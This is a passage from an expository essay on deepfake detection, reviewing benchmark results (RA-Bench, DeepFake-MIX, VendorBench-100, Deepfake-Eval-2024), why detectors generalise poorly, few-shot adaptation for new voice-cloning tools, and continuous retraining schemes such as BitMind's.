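Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media during 2024, is the usual benchmark for testing detectors outside the laboratory. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, leading open-source detectors lost 45% to 50% of their AUC on it compared with academic tests. The best open-source detectors scored 0.56 on images and 0.63 on video, while the best commercial ones scored 0.90 and 0.79. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. Because the results only compare detectors by who distributes them, they give little evidence about whether commercial systems did better because of their training method, fresher data or more money.

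RA-Bench, a test from August 2026, imitates misinformation in which someone takes a real picture of a crisis and generates a video of what supposedly happened next. To build it, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave the first frame of each clip, with a written description, to nine video generators. This produced 16,056 fakes, slightly fewer than nine per clip because some commercial generators refused some requests. They removed the sound and encoded all the videos in the same way so that detectors couldn't rely on differences in file format.

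| Detector | AUC on an earlier test | AUC, open-source generators | AUC, closed generators | Caught, open-source generators | Caught, closed generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 0.814 | 0.473 | 0.422 | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| NPR | 0.676 | 0.538 | 0.509 | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| UnivFD | 0.899 | 0.417 | 0.399 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| ForgeLens | 0.929 | 0.642 | 0.587 | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| DeCoF | 0.815 | 0.634 | 0.589 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
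| D3 | 0.777 | 0.538 | 0.351 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| ReStraV | 0.986 | 0.581 | 0.549 | 9.6% | 5.0% |

*From Liang and colleagues. The last two columns give the share of fakes caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of real videos.*

At that setting, a detector that scored videos at random would catch 5% of fakes. On average, the seven detectors caught 6.0% to 7.5% of the fakes from each open-source generator and 2.8% to 6.4% of those from each closed one. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped, because catching 95% of the fakes would have meant flagging 83% to 92% of the real videos.

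Six of the seven detectors learned from labelled real and fake material, including CNNSpot, the method from the 2019 ProGAN experiment, and UnivFD, Ojha and colleagues' classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings. The seventh, D3, needs no training and relies on a difference that its designers expect between real and generated motion. None of them models genuine videos alone, so their failure is not evidence that a genuine-only detector would have succeeded. D3 also shows that a detector can fail without having learned from fakes. Its AUC on closed generators was 0.351, which means it usually ranked generated videos as more real than genuine ones.

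New generators may not explain the whole drop. LTX, one of the four open-source generators, also produced the fake videos in the earlier test of six of the detectors, though probably in a different version. Their mean AUC was 0.82 on that test and 0.60 on RA-Bench's LTX videos. The real footage had also changed, and news clips of floods and explosions may be as unfamiliar to a detector as the fakes are. The borrowed first frame was not the main obstacle either, since the seven detectors' mean AUC was even lower, at 0.334, when Liang and colleagues generated videos from text alone.

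They also tested ten general-purpose AI models, with no special training in detection, in June and July 2026. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 54% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 28% of the real videos. Developers had fine-tuned two other models on labelled videos for this task. Across five configurations of these two, the proportion of fakes caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4% when the videos were altered to simulate the effects of online sharing.

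In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered real and fake clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. Their dataset, DeepFake-MIX, adds fakes made with 26 current methods. They tested eight detectors, none of them trained only on genuine samples, and all did worse on the social-media clips than on their usual benchmarks. LAA-Net's accuracy, for example, fell from 99% to 69%. Detectors they retrained on DeepFake-MIX generally did well on the clips, which favours supervised training with newer and more varied fakes.

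Some of the damage came from ordinary editing. A standard network trained on DeeperForensics, an older dataset, was 99.8% accurate on clean test data but averaged 69.3% once the researchers added watermarks, subtitles, scrolling comments or stickers. Among beauty filters, heavy skin smoothing raised the share of genuine faces that one network rejected from 27% to 39%, and heavy brightening raised the share of fakes it accepted from 22% to 35%. A detector trained only on genuine samples would have to learn that genuine videos can contain such edits.

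*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 systems on 100 images chosen to be difficult. The systems are five commercial services, seven general-purpose AI models and 24 open-source detectors. The 79 fakes include face swaps, frames from generated videos and real photographs with small AI edits.

| System | Type | AUC | Fakes caught | Real images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
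| Neural Defend | commercial | 0.979 | 98.7% | 14.3% |
| TruthScan | commercial | 0.923 | 35.4% | 0% |
| Hive | commercial | 0.900 | 30.4% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | commercial | 0.890 | 83.5% | 9.5% |
| DRCT | open-source | 0.866 | 35.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini | general-purpose | 0.700 | 51.9% | 4.8% |

*Selected results from Deshmukh and colleagues, with every system at a cutoff of 50%.*

TruthScan and Hive rank images slightly better than Reality Defender but catch fewer than half as many fakes, so a lower cutoff would probably help them. The false rejection rates are very imprecise because the test had only 21 real images. Neural Defend rejected three of them, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

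Most of the open-source detectors are classifiers trained on labelled images, and the general-purpose models had no forgery-specific training. The commercial services' lead could come from training on more recent fakes, but they publish little about their methods, so Deshmukh and colleagues' test can't confirm this.

### When a new generator is not really new

Academic tests may overstate generalisation because many of their "unseen" generators resemble ones from training. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* using deliberately simple detectors. They froze large networks pretrained on ordinary images, video or speech, and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings.

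On AIGVDBench, a test with 31 video generators, the classifier was trained on fakes from only one generator and reached a mean AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best purpose-built detector. On Celeb-DF++, a set of face deepfakes, the classifier reached 0.797 and the best purpose-built detector 0.830. In speech, a classifier trained on ASVspoof 2019 caught an average of 89% of the fakes from 84 English synthesisers, but only 39% from the hardest to detect. The speech test had no genuine recordings, so a detector could have scored well by labelling too much speech as fake.

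Pagon and colleagues then asked why some generators were easier than others. They treated each group of embeddings as a bell-shaped cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measured the Fréchet distance between two clouds:

$$d=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

For each new generator they computed a margin, $\Delta=d_{\text{real}}-d_{\text{fake}}$, the distance from the real training material minus the distance from the nearest known fakes. A large margin means that the new fakes lie much closer to known fakes than to real material. In the earlier example, genuine tablets measure 0 and counterfeits measure 4, with equal spreads. Using squared distances, a new counterfeit at 3 has a margin of $9-1=8$. One at −6 has a margin of $36-100=-64$, so the two-class rule classifies it as genuine.

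The margin predicted which generators the classifier would detect, with rank correlations of 0.94 for video, 0.73 for faces and 0.78 for speech at the most favourable network layers. Distance from real material was a weaker predictor on its own. That makes sense for a classifier trained on fakes, but it leaves open how well a detector trained only on genuine samples would have done. The result also suggests that some generators add little to these tests because their output closely resembles fakes the classifier was trained on.

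Good scores on such tests can therefore be accurate and still not predict how well a detector will do on other videos. Six of the detectors tested on RA-Bench had earlier been tested on videos from AIGVDBench, and their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking on the crisis videos. UnivFD ranked second of the six on the earlier test and last on the crisis videos.

### Retraining instead of predicting

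Supporters of rapid retraining accept most of the criticisms that the other camps make of each other. But once a new generator is in use, a builder can collect its output, add it to the training data and ship a new detector, without guessing what the forgeries look like. On this view, updating the detector quickly after a new forgery appears matters more than how well the old detector generalises.

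The argument is strongest when a few samples are enough. Suppose a bank's fraud team has recordings of ten calls made with a new voice-cloning program. Retraining a whole speech network on ten recordings would risk overfitting, and Zhu and colleagues found that even with the full competition data, adjusting the entire network generalised worse than keeping it frozen. A lighter method, often called few-shot adaptation, leaves the network alone and changes only the decision:

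1. Compute the embeddings of the new fakes and take their average.
2. Subtract the average embedding of genuine recordings. The result, $w$, is the direction in which the new fakes depart from genuine speech.
3. Score each incoming recording by how far its embedding lies along $w$.
4. Set the threshold with held-out genuine recordings.

How many fakes this takes depends on the embedding. If the new fakes differ from genuine speech by a distance $\Delta$, every one of the $d$ measurements has a standard deviation of 1, and the genuine average is already well known, then $k$ fakes give an effective separation of about

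$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+d/k}}$$

The term $d/k$ is the noise left in the average of $k$ fakes, which tilts $w$ away from the right direction. The earlier invented example had 100 measurements and forgeries at a distance of 4. With a false rejection rate of 5%, the gain looks like this:

| New fakes available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fakes caught | 29% | 44% | 63% | 85% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

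*Calculated from the formula; the figure for no fakes is that of the genuine-only detector.*

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples. With 768 measurements, the size of CLIP's embedding, a detector adapted on ten fakes would catch only about 51% of fakes, and reaching 95% would take about 100. So few-shot adaptation works best on a compact embedding in which fakes already stand out somewhat. An occasional wrong label does little harm. If one of the ten "fakes" were a genuine recording, detection would fall from 93% to 91%.

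The threshold in step 4 also matters. A common shortcut labels each recording genuine or fake depending on which group's average is closer. With five samples, noise pushes the fake average so far out that this rule catches only 37% of new fakes instead of 85%.

Fakes collected in practice are also less independent than the ones in this calculation. If ten calls all clone the same customer's voice, $w$ partly describes that customer, and the updated detector may reject the real person. The team can reduce this risk by subtracting genuine recordings of the same speaker in step 2, or by running the program themselves on many voices.

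False rejections also add up when every new program gets its own check. If each check may wrongly reject 0.5% of genuine callers, twenty checks could reject up to 10%. At 0.5%, the ten-sample check also catches only 71% of fakes from the program it was built for, instead of 93%. Few-shot adaptation therefore suits the first days after a new program appears, but eventually the builder has to retrain one detector on everything collected so far.

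### A detector that never stops training

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes a system that does this retraining on a schedule. BitMind, the company behind it, draws on an open competition that pays some participants to supply fakes made with current image and video generators. Others submit detectors and are paid only if their detectors catch those fakes. The competition refreshes its test material about every four hours. BitMind uses the winning designs and the collected data to train its own detectors, which it releases as dated snapshots. The new part of the system is the supply of fakes, since each snapshot is an ordinary supervised detector.

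The company tested successive snapshots of its detectors on material from generators that were missing from the training data of an older, fixed version. Between the fixed version and the latest snapshot, AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. The newer snapshots may well have trained on other output from the same generators. If so, the test fairly measures the benefit of updating, which is meant to add new kinds of forgery to the training data, but it is a poor measure of how well the detectors generalise to unseen generators. The detectors' designs may also have improved between snapshots, so fresh data might not explain the whole gain.

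On Deepfake-Eval-2024, BitMind's April 2026 snapshot had an AUC of 0.915 on images and 0.822 on video, slightly above the best commercial results. But those fakes were already about two years old, so the newer detector had the advantage of being developed after they appeared. Testing how quickly retraining adapts a detector to new fakes would require fakes that appeared after the snapshot. BitMind was also testing its own product, though it has published its testing code.

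The company also reports a weaker result on Deepfake-Eval-2024, where its video detector catches 24% of the fakes when limited to wrongly flagging 1% of real videos. At that setting, if one video in 1,000 on a platform were fake, about 98% of flagged videos would be real.

### Before the first sample arrives

Someone has to be targeted with a new forgery before the builder can train on it. How much this weakens the case for rapid retraining depends on how long forgers keep using the same tool. Suppose fraudsters make 50 fake calls a day for 30 days with a new program, and the bank's existing detector catches 29% of them. Without an update, 1,065 of the 1,500 calls get through. If retraining on ten samples raises detection to 93% after two days, only 169 do. If the update takes two weeks, 553 do.

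Fraudsters who changed programs every two days would cancel the benefit of rapid retraining entirely. A single well-prepared attack would also cancel it, because even an update the next morning would come too late. Deshmukh and colleagues mention a widely reported fraud in which criminals impersonated people on a video call and cost a multinational firm tens of millions of dollars.

Supporters can answer that detector builders don't have to wait for a victim to supply the first sample. Many forgers use programs that anyone can download or rent, so a builder can run each new release and train on its output before it turns up in a fraud. BitMind's competition pays people to do this, and its designers say new generators enter the test material within hours. This works for public tools, but it can't supply samples from a program that a criminal group or government keeps private.

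Another weakness of collecting samples from real attacks is that the bank learns about a fake call only if its detector flags the call or the customer later complains. As in Gronewald and colleagues' accounting simulation, such feedback mostly reveals types of fake that the detector already catches. To find new types, the bank also has to check some accepted calls, for instance by phoning a random sample of customers back on a known number.

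Until the first update, the bank depends on the detector it already has. That detector also affects how soon the update comes. If it flags 29% of the new calls, the fraud team will probably notice the program on the first day, but if it accepts them all, the team has to wait for complaints. A genuine-only or hybrid check can therefore be worth running even if it is too unreliable to block calls by itself, because the team can use its alarms to decide which recordings to listen to first.
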